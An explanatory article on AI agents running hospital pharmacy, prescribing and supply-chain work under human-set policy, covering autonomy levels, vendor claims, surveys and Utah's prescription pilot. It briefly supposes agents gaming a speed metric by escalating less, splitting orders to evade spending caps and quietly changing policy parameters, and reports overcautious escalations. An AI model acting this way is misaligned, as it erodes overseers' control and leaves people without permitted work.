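# Autonomous enterprise operations: AI agents running clinical pathways and supply chains under human policy

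## What it means for agents to run operations under human policy

In autonomous enterprise operations, AI agents do an organisation's daily work and adjust how they do it, while people set the goals, limits and rules. Software vendors and consultancies propose this arrangement for purchasing, logistics and finance, and some health-technology firms propose it for patient care. *The Autonomous Enterprise* (2026), an essay by two executives of the German business-software company SAP, describes the usual split of work, in which "people set priorities, policies, and guardrails" and agents carry out the defined work in the background.

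An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions in other software. For example, an agent might notice a late delivery, find another supplier, place the order and update the accounts, whereas a chatbot that only answers a question about the delivery is not an agent. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by eighteen researchers from universities and from companies including IBM and SAP, counts human staff as agents too, and notes that practitioners may call any tool with a language model inside it an agent. Its distinction between automation and autonomy is more useful. Automation follows predefined steps exactly, whereas an autonomous agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, within limits.

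*Policy* means those goals, limits and rules. A limit on what an agent may do, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted drugs, is an *authority limit*. A policy leaves more open than a procedure does. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reject student work handed in late. A procedure would tell the agent to look up the student, record the details in a database and send an email. A policy could instead forbid the agent to delete the work without informing the student, but let the agent choose the order of the steps.

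The word "policy" also has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. There, a policy is the function π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training produces this function; nobody writes it down as a rule. Calling it a "learned decision rule" helps avoid confusion with a policy that people set, such as a hospital's.

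A *supply chain* is the network of suppliers, warehouses, carriers and buyers that gets goods to the people who use them. A *clinical pathway* is the planned sequence of tests, treatments and decisions for patients with a given condition. *What is a clinical pathway?* (Lawal, Rotter and colleagues, 2016) sets four criteria: a pathway is a structured plan of care across several professions, turns guidelines or evidence into local practice, details the steps with time frames or conditions for moving on, and aims to standardise care for a specific group of patients. Pathways were in use long before AI agents. *Clinical pathways for secondary care and the effects on professional practice* (2025), a Cochrane review of 58 studies, found that pathways used alone probably reduce complications in hospital and shorten stays by about a day, with no clear effect on deaths.

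### One stock order and one repeat prescription

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) defines agents as software that can sense, decide and act. They work in a loop, with a fourth step of measuring the result so that the agents or their supervisors can improve on it. Two hypothetical cases show where human policy applies.

Take a hospital pharmacy that uses 40 vials of an antibiotic a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and waits four days for a delivery. The pharmacy wants a 95% chance of not running out during the wait. If daily use is roughly normal and one day's use does not affect the next, a standard formula gives the stock level at which to reorder:

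R = dL + zσ√L = (40 × 4) + (1.65 × 10 × √4) = 193 vials

Here *d* is average daily use, *L* the delivery time in days, σ the standard deviation of daily use, and *z* the number that corresponds to the 95% target.

The agent senses that stock has fallen to 190. It decides to reorder, compares suppliers on the hospital's approved list, and picks a quantity that keeps the order under the spending cap. It acts by sending the purchase order and recording it in the accounts. Over the following days it measures the delivery time, any shortage on the wards and, later, the number of vials that expire unused. If the only approved supplier with vials available quotes a price above the cap, the agent hands the case to a human buyer instead of acting, which is an *escalation*. Vendors already describe similar ordering. In SAP's *What is an Autonomous Enterprise?*, agents watch inventory thresholds and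 start replenishment.

People have shaped this order in several places. They set the goal (the 95% target) and the limits on the agent's authority (the cap and the supplier list). They also chose what to count afterwards, which determines what the agent can improve.

A repeat prescription follows the same loop. A clinician has agreed that a patient may keep receiving a blood-pressure tablet without a new consultation each time, and the patient asks for two more months. The agent reads the request, the date of the last issue, the patient's other medicines and the latest kidney test. Clinic policy lets it reissue only listed drugs, and only if the kidney test is less than a year old and no other clinician has since added a medicine that might interact. If all these conditions hold, the agent sends the prescription to a pharmacy; otherwise, it escalates the request to a pharmacist or doctor.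 Afterwards it can record whether the patient collected the tablets and, eventually, the next blood-pressure reading.

The hospital's stock orders and the clinic's prescriptions differ in *reversibility*, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action, and in how soon mistakes become visible. The hospital can usually cancel a stock order before dispatch, perhaps for a fee. The clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, but nobody can undo a month of tablets already swallowed. The effects of a bad stock order appear within days, while those of a bad prescription may take months to appear and be hard to separate from everything else that has happened to the patient. A clinic that wants quick numbers will be tempted to measure the minutes from request to issue, which is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that people optimise because it is easy to measure, in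 place of what they care about. An agent optimising for that time would score better by escalating fewer requests.

The clinic also has to decide how its pharmacist will oversee the agent's prescriptions. With a *human in the loop*, the pharmacist approves each prescription before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, prescriptions go out without individual approval, but the pharmacist monitors them and can step in. Dumas and colleagues describe both arrangements. In their private banking example of the first, an executive must approve an agent's investment recommendations before anyone executes them. In the autonomous systems they describe, people supervise and intervene only to prevent unwanted consequences. Many real designs fall in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls a user an "approver" if the agent consults them only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state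 or meets a condition the user set beforehand. In the same scheme, an "observer" has only activity logs and an emergency off switch.

### Tuning, learning and redesign

Vendors and researchers call a system "self-optimising" if it changes its own settings, decision rules or workflow in response to measured outcomes. Those are three quite different powers, so a buyer should ask which one the system has.

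The mildest case is tuning a number inside a fixed rule. If the pharmacy's use of the antibiotic rises from 40 to 50 vials a day and nothing else changes, the agent re-estimates *d* and the reorder level moves from 193 to 233. People still own the formula, the target and the cap. This is mostly harmless, but the formula also contains *z*, which depends on the target. Raising the target from 95% to 99% changes *z* from 1.65 to 2.33 and the reorder level from 193 to 207. Demand data can't settle whether those 14 extra vials, some of which may expire, are worth the lower risk of a shortage, because that is a judgement about patients and money. An agent with permission to tune "the parameters" could change *z* without anyone noticing that policy had changed.

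An agent can go further and replace the formula with a decision rule it learns from past orders and their results, covering when to order, how much and from whom. It might learn to order early before public holidays, or to split orders between two suppliers. In the clinic, it might learn which requests to escalate. People no longer choose the rule and may not be able to read it. They still choose the objective (such as how many wasted vials equal one shortage), the actions open to the agent, and the evidence required before the new rule replaces the old one.

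Redesigning the workflow changes who does what, and in what order. An agent might merge the pharmacy's ordering with the wards', or drop a second check that rarely finds an error. Dumas and colleagues include this power in their definition of an agentic system, in which improvements "may be autonomously discovered, validated, and applied". People then keep only the power to set the goals and outer limits and, if they insist on it, to veto each redesign. The veto seems worth insisting on in a hospital, where a step that looks wasteful may guard against a rare error.

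Calvanese and colleagues distinguish *adaptation*, a local fix for a single case that leaves the process unchanged, from *evolution*, a lasting change to the process. An agent that uses a courier once because a van broke down has adapted. They expect the two to influence each other. Fixes that keep working become candidates for the permanent process model, and so for the limits within which agents act, which their manifesto calls the "frame". Under this design, agents' own habits can become policy. Whether people still set the policy then depends on whether a person must approve turning a habit into a rule.

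### From autonomic computing to language-model agents

In March 2001 Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, proposed that people set goals for computer systems and leave the systems to run themselves. He called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious thought. He was worried that computer systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. Kephart and Chess (2003) developed the proposal in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. In their design, an "autonomic manager" monitors a resource, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge throughout. The resource could be a disk drive, a database or, at the highest level, an individual business.

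Kephart and Chess used "self-optimisation" mainly for systems that tune their own parameters, though they also wanted systems to find and install their own upgrades. Their account of policy still applies. They expected that people would have to supply "the goals and constraints" that govern a system's actions, and that such systems would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. They concluded that engineers would have to ensure that the goals are right and that systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong. Software that enforces limits helps with the second task, but only where someone has anticipated the need for a limit and written it.

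Dumas and colleagues trace business software from workflow systems, which tracked work and passed it between people, to rules engines, which made routine decisions, and then to robotic process automation, in which scripts imitate a person's clicks and typing in other programs. Scripts suit repetitive work with predictable variations. When a case falls outside the script, the software stops or waits for a person.

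An agent built on a language model can read a supplier's unexpected email, work out that it concerns a discontinued product and look for a substitute, all without a script. Calvanese and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models brings uncertainty that is difficult to test and debug. Kephart and Chess imagined software managers whose workings engineers would specify, whereas the present proposal gives a similar job to systems whose behaviour their builders can only partly predict.

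### Five levels of autonomy

Kephart and Chess expected the change to come in stages, with systems first collecting information, then advising, and then acting on lower-level decisions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this sort to an earlier ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also points to the levels of driving automation, developed later, as a scale that regulators and industry can use.

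Sergii Gorpynich offered a five-level version for whole companies in *The shift from workflow automation to autonomous enterprises*, a TechRadar opinion article of June 2026. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Star, a firm that develops such systems for clients, so he has a commercial interest in companies becoming autonomous. He defines the levels as follows.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
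|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted automation | Helps staff as a copilot | Make the decisions and operate the company's systems |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Decides and acts in narrow domains, within thresholds | Handle exceptions and supervise decisions |
| 3. Cross-functional autonomy | Several agents coordinate across departments and optimise for outcomes, not a fixed workflow | Not stated |
| 4. Near-autonomous enterprise | Plans, executes, monitors and corrects work within policy | Define strategy and ethics, and set policy |
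| 5. Fully autonomous enterprise | Sets sub-goals, reorganises the work and refines strategy within agreed bounds | Act as the board and as the authority on ethics and risk |

The pharmacy agent that orders within a cap and escalates the rest is at level 2. Vendors advertise level 4, where agents run operations and people set policy. An agent free to redesign the workflow is approaching level 5. The blank at level 3 is awkward because agents at that level start to pass work to each other across departments, and it is least obvious who should be watching them.

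Gorpynich's timetable in *Beyond enterprise SaaS*, an article on Star's own website, is more cautious than the title. He thinks a realistic goal for the next two to five years is to move from level 2 to level 3, and only in high-volume domains that already have good data, clear ownership and strong controls. He gives no data for this estimate, and a supplier's estimate might be expected to be optimistic. Even so, level 3 is a full level below the arrangement on sale, which SAP (2026) announced on 6 October with a quotation from its chief executive: "The Autonomous Enterprise has arrived." Gorpynich advises clients to begin with constrained, reversible actions under human approval and to widen the agents' scope as confidence grows.

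The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rates a single agent by its user's role. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only in specified circumstances. A company at Gorpynich's level 2, where people handle the exceptions, could have many agents at level 4 on the other scale.

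## The case for letting agents run operations

Proponents first point to the time companies lose when work passes between departments. Dominik Metzger, who heads SAP's supply chain products, blames lost value on "fragmented handoffs, delayed decisions, and manual work" in the company's 2026 account of its supply chain plans. He wants software to turn a machine's warning into a repair job immediately; today the warning joins a queue. People would still set the goals and make the decisions that need judgement.

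Suppose a hospital pharmacy's antibiotic supplier announces a two-week delay. The pharmacist tells purchasing, purchasing finds a more expensive supplier, finance approves the price, a doctor agrees to a different vial size, and a ward manager changes the instructions for nurses. If each of these five people needs 20 minutes but only gets to the task a day after it arrives, less than two hours of work takes five days. If the hospital uses 40 vials a day and reorders when 193 are left, it will run out before the fifth person has finished. An agent with access to the stock records, supplier list and budget could place the order the same day the delay is announced.

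If a person must approve every step, much of the waiting returns. Say a buyer can review ten orders an hour and agents send eight. If orders arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from an order's arrival to its approval:

W = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 hours

Here μ is the number of orders the buyer can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. If the agents speed up and send 9.5 orders an hour, the average time rises to two hours, and at ten the queue grows without limit. But if the hospital sets a spending cap and only one order in five exceeds it, the buyer receives 1.9 an hour and the average time falls to about seven minutes. This is a good argument for having people focus on setting limits and handling exceptions.

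This argument is about speed, though, and a fast order can still be wrong. Some of the waiting also yields information, since the doctor may know why a ward can't use the other vial size. And the hospital could remove part of the delay by connecting its departments' software with ordinary automation. The research firm Gartner (2025) noted that many tasks now presented as work for agents do not require them.

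In health care, proponents add that clinicians are scarce and that care varies without reason. Time clinicians spend reissuing stable prescriptions leaves them less for patients whose condition is uncertain. Two patients with the same blood pressure and history may get different treatment because their doctors have different habits. An agent that followed the clinical pathway every time would free clinicians' time and remove that difference. Utah is piloting a version of this for prescription renewals.

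A shortage of staff justifies delegating a task to an agent only if checking the agent's work takes less time than doing the task. The Cochrane review found fewer complications and shorter stays from clinical pathways alone, so a hospital can get some of the benefit of consistency without agents. Some variation in care is also justified, such as when a patient is too frail for the standard dose. Some health organisations are building agents for more modest work than running operations. One that the consultancy Deloitte interviewed for a 2026 survey is building a system in which agents look up nearby clinics and a patient's share of the bill, and another agent combines the answers.

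### What SAP launched and what arrived

On 12 May 2026, SAP (2026) launched what it calls the Autonomous Enterprise. It consists of a platform for building and governing agents, a suite of business applications that agents can operate, and Joule Work, a workspace where staff describe the result they want in ordinary language. SAP promised more than 50 "assistants" to coordinate over 200 specialised agents. One assistant would cut the financial close, the checking and reconciling of accounts at the end of a period, "from weeks to days".

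Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) names ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Workday among the vendors hoping to do much the same as SAP. SAP's plan is easier to check than most because the company published release dates.

Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, said that 80% accuracy may do for consumer applications but "is just not good enough" for critical business work, according to SAP's 2026 report of his keynote. An agent that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, completes the whole task correctly only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole task, it needs about 99.8% accuracy at each step. Klein proposes giving agents a map of a company's data and processes, but the keynote report includes no measured accuracy for agents that have one.

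The planned dates in the table come from SAP's 2026 launch guide. The outcomes come from SAP's highlights of its April–June 2026 releases, its SAP Connect announcement of 6 October, and ITWeb's report from the TechEd conference in late October, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*.

| Product | Plan in May 2026 | Evidence by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Joule Work | Early adopters first; general release October–December | Chief technology officer Philipp Herzig said it was generally available |
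| AI-assisted contract drafting | General release in June | On general release by the end of June |
| Closing, Billing, Tax and Compliance, and Accounts Receivable Assistants | General release April–June | Not in the April–June highlights; PwC and Nestlé described the billing and receivables assistants in October |
| Manufacturing Assistant | General release April–June | Not in the April–June highlights |
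| Sourcing Assistant | General release in June | Novartis had "recently launched a pilot" in October |
| Planning Assistant and Batch Release Assistant | General release October–December | Deadline not yet passed |

Joule Work and contract drafting arrived on time. It is unclear whether the finance, manufacturing and sourcing assistants did, because a list of highlights can omit a finished product, and Novartis may be piloting something that other customers can already buy. Joule Work was only beginning its rollout to customers on the day Klein said the Autonomous Enterprise had "arrived".

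The order of the releases also matters for policy. In the May plan, a register of agents was available immediately, but central management of agents' access rights and tools for tracing agents' actions were due in July–September, a quarter after the first finance assistants. SAP says its assistants work within a company's existing authorisations and audit trails and that customers control the level of autonomy, so early buyers would have had some controls, but not all of the central ones.

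Most of the customers SAP quoted in October do not describe agents running operations. Nestlé's assistant recommends the next action to its finance teams. PwC's helps staff find billing problems earlier, and the head of procurement at Novartis spoke of "our vision". People still make the decisions in these accounts, so the systems described rank near the bottom of Gorpynich's scale.

An Argentine airport operator comes closer to the proposal. Its staff set safety thresholds, service levels and playbooks for winter operations, and an agent organises the work at airports in Patagonia. SAP credits the agent with a 16% cut in direct costs and 90% less administrative effort, but does not describe how these reductions were measured.

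### The Takeda figures

SAP's most prominent supply chain example at the launch was Takeda, a drug manufacturer. SAP says Takeda "is achieving" productivity gains of up to 10%, up to 25% less revenue lost to stock-outs, and up to 5% less safety stock. These are vendor claims, and they give maximum rather than typical results.

Until someone publishes Takeda's results, it seems safer to read the 10% and 25% figures as forecasts. SAP's product page, *Autonomous Regulated Manufacturing*, displays them beside a quotation from a Takeda executive, who says that the company "is deploying" SAP's agents and "aims" to reduce complexity. In a footnote, SAP describes the page's value estimates as "projections based on industry benchmarks". The main assistant for this kind of manufacturing, the Batch Release Assistant, was not due for general release until the last quarter of 2026, though Takeda may have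 had early access.

The pharmacy formula helps show what they would require. Safety stock, the part of the reorder level that covers uncertainty, is zσ√L, or 33 vials in the example. A 5% cut removes fewer than two of them. If demand is as variable as before and deliveries take as long, holding less safety stock means more stock-outs. To reduce both safety stock and stock-outs, an agent has to forecast demand better or shorten the wait for deliveries. Takeda could measure either directly, and a published before-and-after comparison would be better evidence than the percentages.

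### More agents, but no more firms reporting profit

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at about 22%. Yet only 37% of respondents reported that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, compared with 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

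This result is disappointing for proponents, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The earnings question covers all AI, including chatbots. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, and scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The growth in agents was confined to large companies, which accounted for 595 of the roughly 1,630 respondents whose company size was known. Even if every large company that newly scaled agents had begun to report an effect on earnings, the overall share reporting one would have risen by only about five percentage points. If half had, the rise would have been hard to tell from sampling noise.

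Other answers support the proponents' case better. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, about 41% reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Of those who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. If the delay argument is right, large personal gains should have little effect on company earnings, because faster individuals don't help much if their work still waits in the next department's queue. SAP's head of AI strategy, Florian Kunzke, told ITWeb that the company wants to close this gap. But people may also overestimate their own productivity, and running costs may absorb the gains. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said such costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

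Gartner is more pessimistic about individual projects. In June 2025 it forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It also accused vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and scripts as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. Gartner did not explain in the announcement how it reached the 40% figure, and its poll of 3,412 webinar attendees was about investment, not cancellation. It reasoned partly that models at the time couldn't pursue complex business goals unaided, but models have improved a great deal since. Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, so it expected the technology to spread even as many projects failed.

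SAP's cloud revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, and Klein said in SAP's 2026 results statement that the Autonomous Enterprise strategy "is being adopted". This is evidence that customers are buying, but it does little to show what returns they get, which would appear in their own accounts.

### Unprepared companies, or an excuse?

Proponents reply that companies have put agents on top of poor data and unchanged processes. At the launch, Klein accepted that returns were limited and warned that simply plugging agents into existing systems would produce no value. "No AI agent can compensate for a broken data model," he said. Despite its doubts, Gartner also thinks that rethinking workflows from the ground up is often the best way to succeed.

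Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations that were all at least piloting agents. Only 15% had reached large-scale use of several coordinated agents. 16% called their business processes prepared for agents, and 5% called them highly prepared. 72% named the lack of a unified data foundation as an obstacle, and 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents, which better data alone would not fix. An AI architect at a healthcare company said that redesigning processes was too expensive, because only adding agents to existing ones could show a return within three to six months.

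SAP and the consultancies that make this reply also have a commercial interest in it, because SAP sells data platforms and cloud migrations and the consultancies sell redesign. The reply may still be true, but a company could use it to explain away any failure by deciding afterwards that the site had not been ready.

A fair test must separate the effect of the agents from that of the preparation. A company with many warehouses could randomly assign them to four groups: no change, agents only, preparation only (cleaner data and a redesigned process), or both. It would write down beforehand what counts as prepared, then compare stock-outs and total costs, including the software and the staff time spent checking it. If the reply is right, agents will achieve little in the unprepared warehouses and a lot in the prepared ones. If the prepared warehouses do just as well without agents, the gains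 come from the preparation. Field trials of inventory systems come closer to this test than any survey of executives.

McKinsey's survey allows a rough comparison between organisations that redesigned their workflows and those that did not. Tinkoff and colleagues single out "high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them report fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Given the group sizes, 92 and 1,429, about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned their workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of the rest. Redesign is therefore associated with much better odds of meeting this high bar, though most of those who redesigned still missed it. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to redesign and to profit. High performers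 were also more likely to have settled when a person must check a model's output, so taking people out of the process does not seem to explain their better results.

In Deloitte's survey, 31% of leaders expected their organisations to have rebuilt about half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% expected this within four. If they keep to that timetable and the share reporting any effect on earnings is still near 37% in 2030, companies' lack of preparation will no longer convincingly explain why that share is so low.

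## The case for granting autonomy one task at a time

Some people who want companies to use agents would grant autonomy for one kind of task at a time, and they reject making a whole enterprise autonomous. An agent would earn permission for each kind of task and lose it if its performance fell. A hospital could let an agent reorder dressings on its own but only draft prescription renewals, and a perfect record with dressings would not count towards permission to prescribe.

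Many articles that argue for granting autonomy one task at a time come from suppliers, but the view also has official and scholarly support. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, tells organisations to consider how much error a task can tolerate and how easily someone could reverse the agent's actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats both as properties of the task and calls for stricter controls on a financial trade or an external email than on a draft. For clinical AI, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes expanding an agent's rights only as evidence accumulates.

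### How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it?

In an opinion article for the Financial Express, Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, asks these two questions of every action. The answers give four settings, shown here with hypothetical examples.

| If the agent is wrong | Clinical action | Supply action | Financial action | Arun's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
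| Serious, hard to undo | Renew a blood thinner | Destroy a vaccine batch that may have overheated | Send $2 million to a new bank account | A person authorises it |
| Serious, easy to undo | Move a cancer patient's scan | Suspend a medicine supplier | Freeze payments to a small supplier | The agent may act if exposure limits, error detection and rollback are robust |
| Minor, hard to undo | Text a patient a clinic reminder | Order custom-printed labels | Pay a $30 courier bill | Narrow permissions, with checks before acting |
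| Minor, easy to undo | Book a room for a routine check-up | Reserve a delivery slot | Label an expense in draft accounts | The agent acts alone within tested limits |

The actions in the second row need the most care. Suppose an agent wrongly postpones the scan by six weeks. A clerk can change the booking in a minute, but if nobody notices until the fifth week, the tumour has had five weeks to grow. Likewise, the small supplier may get its money on Monday, after failing to pay its staff on Friday. As Arun says, reversing an action does not necessarily repair the harm. It seems better to ask whether someone will notice the error in time to prevent the harm.

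One of IMDA's case studies shows how easily a task can be misjudged as reversible. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%. The safest group includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible, with no lasting damage from errors. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, locking the account again won't recover any files the impostor has copied.

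*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) says that an action's reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. Requiring a manager's approval may prevent a mistaken order to destroy vaccine, but it doesn't make the destruction reversible. The hospital could instead change the action by having the agent quarantine the batch for two days before anyone destroys it.

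### Why competence does not settle permission

A rough formula combines the two questions with the agent's error rate. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *d* the share of errors a reviewer would catch, *H* the harm that remains after people have undone what they can, and *c* the cost of a review. Reviewing each action is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c

If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a review costs $5, a review is worth its cost when *H* exceeds $625. The $30 courier bill falls far below that. The $2 million transfer would justify a review even if the agent erred only once in 100,000 transfers, since the expected saving would be $16. Few hospitals would put a dollar value on patient harm this way, but the formula shows that a very competent agent may still need approval, because competence lowers *p* but not *H*, which depends on the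 action and its setting.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil, where all six authors work, rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. The capability rating caps the permission rating, and reviewers then lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work through several steps unaided, but a person must approve its consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. Zheng and colleagues also note that a less capable system may warrant more freedom if its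 scope is narrow. The pharmacy's fixed reorder formula is a good candidate for this.

On their permission scale, the vendors' proposal that people only set policy would be at the top level, which they nickname "mind off". They expect most real applications to stay at the bottom three levels, where people carry out the work, take advice or supervise. They give no error rates for either system, so it is hard to tell whether the company has been too cautious or not cautious enough.

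### Climbing the ladder, and coming back down

An agent usually starts by recommending actions to a person. Next it acts within thresholds and escalates everything else, and eventually it may act alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes a similar three-level scale for medical agents and judges that no current system fully reaches the top level. Evidence for letting agents act alone is scarce in prescribing, where *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of an autonomous system.

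*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out the evidence a hospital should gather while clinicians keep control. The hospital would first test each component on measures such as how often it makes unsafe recommendations and whether it suits different groups of patients. The agent would then run on live cases with its recommendations hidden from clinicians. If it passed, a prospective study would test whether its advice helped. Each step needs acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named owners and a way to reverse it.

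Those tests can justify letting an agent recommend actions. To let it act within thresholds, a clinic also needs evidence that the agent recognises the cases it should escalate. Letting the agent act alone requires a low rate of serious errors across all cases in its scope and a tested way to stop it.

Utah's prescription pilot grants AI autonomy separately for each class of drug. The state let Doctronic, a health-technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions from a list of 190 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, after which the AI renews that class without them, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

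A run of 250 clean reviews is a small sample for detecting a rare but serious error. If reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 250 reviews, that limit is 1.2%, or one renewal in 83. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews. A drug class may also contain several drugs with different dangers, so some could enter the autonomous stage after only a few checks.

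*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the AI company Pheo, proposes exact rules for moving an agent between levels of autonomy. The system tracks each skill separately and counts how often people correct the agent. An agent can be promoted if its correction rate is no higher than a set ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier, and if a named person authorises the change. Where a validated scoring tool exists, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. The system demotes the agent without authorisation as soon as corrections rise too far or the cases become too unfamiliar.

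If the ceiling is 2% and a pharmacist corrects 8%, 5%, 3% and then 2% of the agent's renewals in four successive batches, the agent qualifies for promotion. But under a literal reading of the rule, an agent that had been perfect from the start would never qualify, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall. A low rate may also mean that the pharmacist has stopped checking carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors to find out.

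After promotion, the agent acts alone and people rarely correct it, so the correction rate can stay low while quality declines. The clinic would have to keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's actions for automatic demotion to work. Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't settle whether their rules are safe. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and another language model as the judge, and it measured the quality of answers rather than the results of promoting or demoting an agent.

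### Small permissions that add up

A limit on each action may not limit the total. Chandra, in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, warns that many permitted actions could add up to an exposure nobody meant to approve. He runs an AI company, but arithmetic supports him. If five purchasing agents may each spend up to $5,000 an order and each place 20 orders a day, they can commit $500,000 a day without escalating any order. An agent can also get around the limit by splitting a $20,000 purchase into five orders of $4,000.

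Errors add up in the same way. One doctor who misreads a kidney test affects one patient, and other doctors will probably make different mistakes. An agent that misreads the format of a laboratory's reports may repeat the mistake for every patient whose tests go there. IMDA gives the supply chain example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are too large or too small in later steps. Taken together, these orders do not belong in the bottom row of the grid, even though each one might on its own.

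The obvious reply is to cap the total as well as each action. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything outside the authorised limits. A hospital could similarly set a daily spending limit shared by all its purchasing agents, so that splitting an order or adding an agent would not let them spend more.

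Cumulative caps work well for money, which is easy to add up, but are less reliable for risks that nobody has thought to count. Purchasing agents that always choose the cheapest approved supplier could stay within every spending cap and still leave the hospital dependent on one factory. To prevent this, the hospital would need a separate limit on each supplier's share of orders. Somebody would also have to review the combined effect of the agents' decisions regularly to identify other limits the hospital needs.

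### Pressure to raise the thresholds

When agents succeed at one step, the remaining human checks seem slower. In the earlier example of a delayed antibiotic, five people each took a day to act. If agents take over four of those steps, finance's one-day price approval accounts for nearly all the remaining delay. Managers will want to remove that approval next, whether or not there is new evidence about price approvals.

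Utah's pilot shows the same pressure. Doctronic initially charged $4 a renewal, which would cover two minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. By July, the company expected to remove physicians from the process soon, according to *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, The Insider's Russian summary of Associated Press reporting. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had already alleged that financial motives overrode the need for medical review of the programme itself.

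TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five-month results that could support either side. The percentages imply that for every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 cases. Physicians wanted more information before about 65 of the renewals and thought about 87 of the escalations were overcautious. A company concerned mainly with the overcautious escalations will want a looser threshold, but loosening it could also increase the number of renewals that physicians question. Wanting another laboratory result does not prove that a renewal was dangerous, but without physicians, those 65 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy.

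State officials called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said they were not rushing to reduce it. The Insider reports that the pilot also narrowed the permissions after safety complaints, dropping several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat.

Rules can make such restraint less dependent on the people in charge. A company can set the criteria for giving an agent more autonomy before it sees the results, and leave the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on volume. It can also let permissions expire. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's (2026) agreement with Doctronic, for example, lasts 12 months. Expiry helps only if renewal requires new evidence, because a routine extension would keep the old threshold without testing it.

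### When the model changes

A track record applies to a particular system. If a vendor replaces the language model inside a prescribing agent, 3,000 clean reviews of the old version provide little direct evidence about the new one, which may be better on average but worse at detecting a missing kidney test. Health-policy scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after a buyer has accepted it and the changed tool gets less scrutiny than the original did.

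Proponents reply that permission should end when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that set an agent's maximum autonomy for a given model, set of instructions, tools and working environment. IMDA advises that a model update or a change in autonomy may need a full governance review. For coding agents, *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting an agent if an upgrade worsens a quality measure when the system replays its tests.

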